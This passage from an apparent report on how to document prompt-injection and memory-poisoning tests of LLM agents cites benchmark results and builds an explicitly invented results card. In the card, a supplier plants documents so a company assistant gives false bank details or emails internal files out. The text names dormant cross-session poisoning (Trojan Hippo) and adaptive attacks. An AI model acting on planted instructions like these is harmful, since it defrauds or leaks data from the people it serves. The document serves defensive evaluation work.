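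*LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) surveys 100 papers, of which 10% measure attack success rate and 3% measure overhead. The agents in these papers mostly do security work themselves, such as finding software flaws or testing networks. Most of the papers never attack the agent, so they have no reason to report an attack success rate, and the 10% doesn't show that defense papers neglect it.

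The survey's lists of papers allow a fairer calculation. Ten papers report an attack success rate. Three of them also report the overhead of a safety measure, and four report the trade-off between security and usefulness. Only one, on a vulnerability scanner called ZT-ICAS, reports both. The sample is tiny, but it agrees with the larger audits in that papers commonly measure attacks and much less often measure a defense's overhead or its effect on usefulness.

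Audits also go out of date. Chu reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that carry over from one session to another. Chang and colleagues now list two benchmarks that test poisoned memory. In one, Trojan Hippo, the planted instruction stays inactive until the user makes a related request in a later session.

### How developers and government testers state results

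Model developers face the same reporting choices as academic authors, and a good format can be short. For Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, Anthropic identified the attacker (an adaptive tool called Shade, from Gray Swan) and gave success rates after one, ten and a hundred attempts, as quoted by Narisetty and colleagues. If all scenarios were equally hard, a hundred independent attempts would have broken 99% of them, but the observed figure was 63%. A single rate would have hidden how much the scenarios differ in difficulty.

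Those three rates don't show how many ordinary tasks the agent completed or whether separate filters were running. Filters can change what a result measures. The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena tested models without their vendors' filters, while the later test of Gemini Flash 3.6 left Google's external protections on, so its result describes something closer to a product. Both kinds of result are worth publishing, because a buyer needs results with the vendor's protections on, and a company that builds its own protections around a model needs results without them.

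Government testers at CAISI report a separate success rate for each attacker goal, which lets readers tell minor harms from serious ones. The SLOT card would record the objective of each attack but not its severity.

### Could a standard card do harm?

Any fixed standard encourages developers to optimize for the standard itself. A developer who knows that buyers will look at a particular utility score can tune the defense on those tasks, and one who has to fill in "adaptive status" can run a weak attack and write "yes". Tuning is mainly a problem with fixed scenarios, which a card doesn't have to use. Testers can keep some scenarios private and replace them regularly. New cases need not be scarce, since Chang and colleagues' generator produced an acceptable variant for 35 of its 40 cases on the first try and for all 40 within three tries.

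Weak attacks are harder to prevent, because a reporting form can't show whether researchers tried hard to break a defense. It can require evidence that the attack works somewhere. Liu and colleagues describe a study in which researchers tried to reconstruct deleted clinical notes from their stored vectors. On the unprotected system, the reconstructed text scored only 0.009 on an overlap scale from 0 to 1. Because the attack failed even without the defense, a low score with it would not have shown that the defense worked. Any entry for adaptive status should include the same attacker's success rate against the undefended system, and preferably also against a defense that others have broken.

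Full disclosure can help attackers, because publishing a working attack document would spare them the work of finding one. A card should therefore report the method, budget and results but can omit the attack text, which vetted testers can get on request. Researchers can also limit the harm through their choice of targets. Dahal and Xiong, for example, released their code and records but tested no live systems.

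Most of the fields give an attacker very little. Knowing that a filter wrongly flags 1% of clean documents, or that a model judged the answers, doesn't help anyone write a better injection. A company does have good reason to withhold details of an unpatched weakness in its product until it has a fix. Keeping the design itself secret is a poor long-term defense because, as Kerckhoffs argued, attackers may learn the design anyway. It also means customers can't check the company's claims. When a company can't publish everything, giving an independent tester full access is a reasonable compromise.

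### An invented card for the company assistant

Every result in this card is invented. The company has switched on two defenses, a fast filter that inspects retrieved documents and the rule that blocks email to outside addresses. Its testers use the same 200 scenarios as before, 100 for each of the supplier's two goals. Asterisks mark lines that the SLOT card doesn't require.

| Field | False bank details | Internal document emailed out |
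|---|---|---|
| Surface | Collection, before retrieval | Collection, before retrieval |
| Defense layer | During retrieval (filter) | No exact match; nearest is access control (email rule) |
| Objective | Integrity | Confidentiality |
| Target | Future questions, exact wording unknown | Future questions, exact wording unknown |
| Knowledge and access | Knows both defenses; can add a document but can't see real replies | Same |
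| Budget | One planted document per scenario, after up to 20 revisions on a copy of the assistant | Same |
| Attacker's cost* | $300 for the copy and the search, then $20 per attempt | Same |
| Victim setup | Named model version, five documents per question, both defenses on | Same |
| Assumptions | Suppliers can write to the shared folder | Staff never need the assistant to email outsiders |
| Adaptive status | Revised against the copy with both defenses running | Same |
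| Judge* | A model flags answers that endorse the planted account; people read all flagged answers and 50 others | A program checks the log of sent email |
| Success without defenses* | 78 of 100 | 55 of 100 |
| Success with defenses, fixed document* | 12 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Success with defenses, revised document | 34 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Uncertainty (95% interval for the line above) | 25% to 44% | 0% to 4% |
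| Utility | 368 → 352 of 400 ordinary requests completed | Same test |
| False positives* | Filter flagged 20 of 2,000 clean documents | Rule blocks every outside email, harmless or not |
| Latency (median full answer) | 3.00 → 3.02 seconds | Same test |
| Tester and date* | Outside firm, December 2026 | Same |
| Not tested* | Several planted documents; attacks meant to cause refusals | Leaks through other tools |

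The company could advertise an attack success rate of 17%, or 34 successes in 200 scenarios, but all 34 came from one half of the test. The email rule stopped all 100 attacks in the other half. All email has to pass through that rule, which is better evidence of its security than the 100 failed attacks. How much the rule disrupts ordinary work depends on whether anyone needs to email outsiders, and the 400 ordinary requests can't test that if none of them involves an outside address.

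The filter is much weaker than it looked against the fixed document. At a success rate of 34%, the supplier would spend about $360 on average to get one false answer, including the $300 for the search. A diverted invoice could be worth $20,000. A faster filter or a slightly lower false-positive rate wouldn't change that calculation much. The company would do better to stop suppliers from writing to the folder, or to have the assistant take bank details only from a record that suppliers can't edit.
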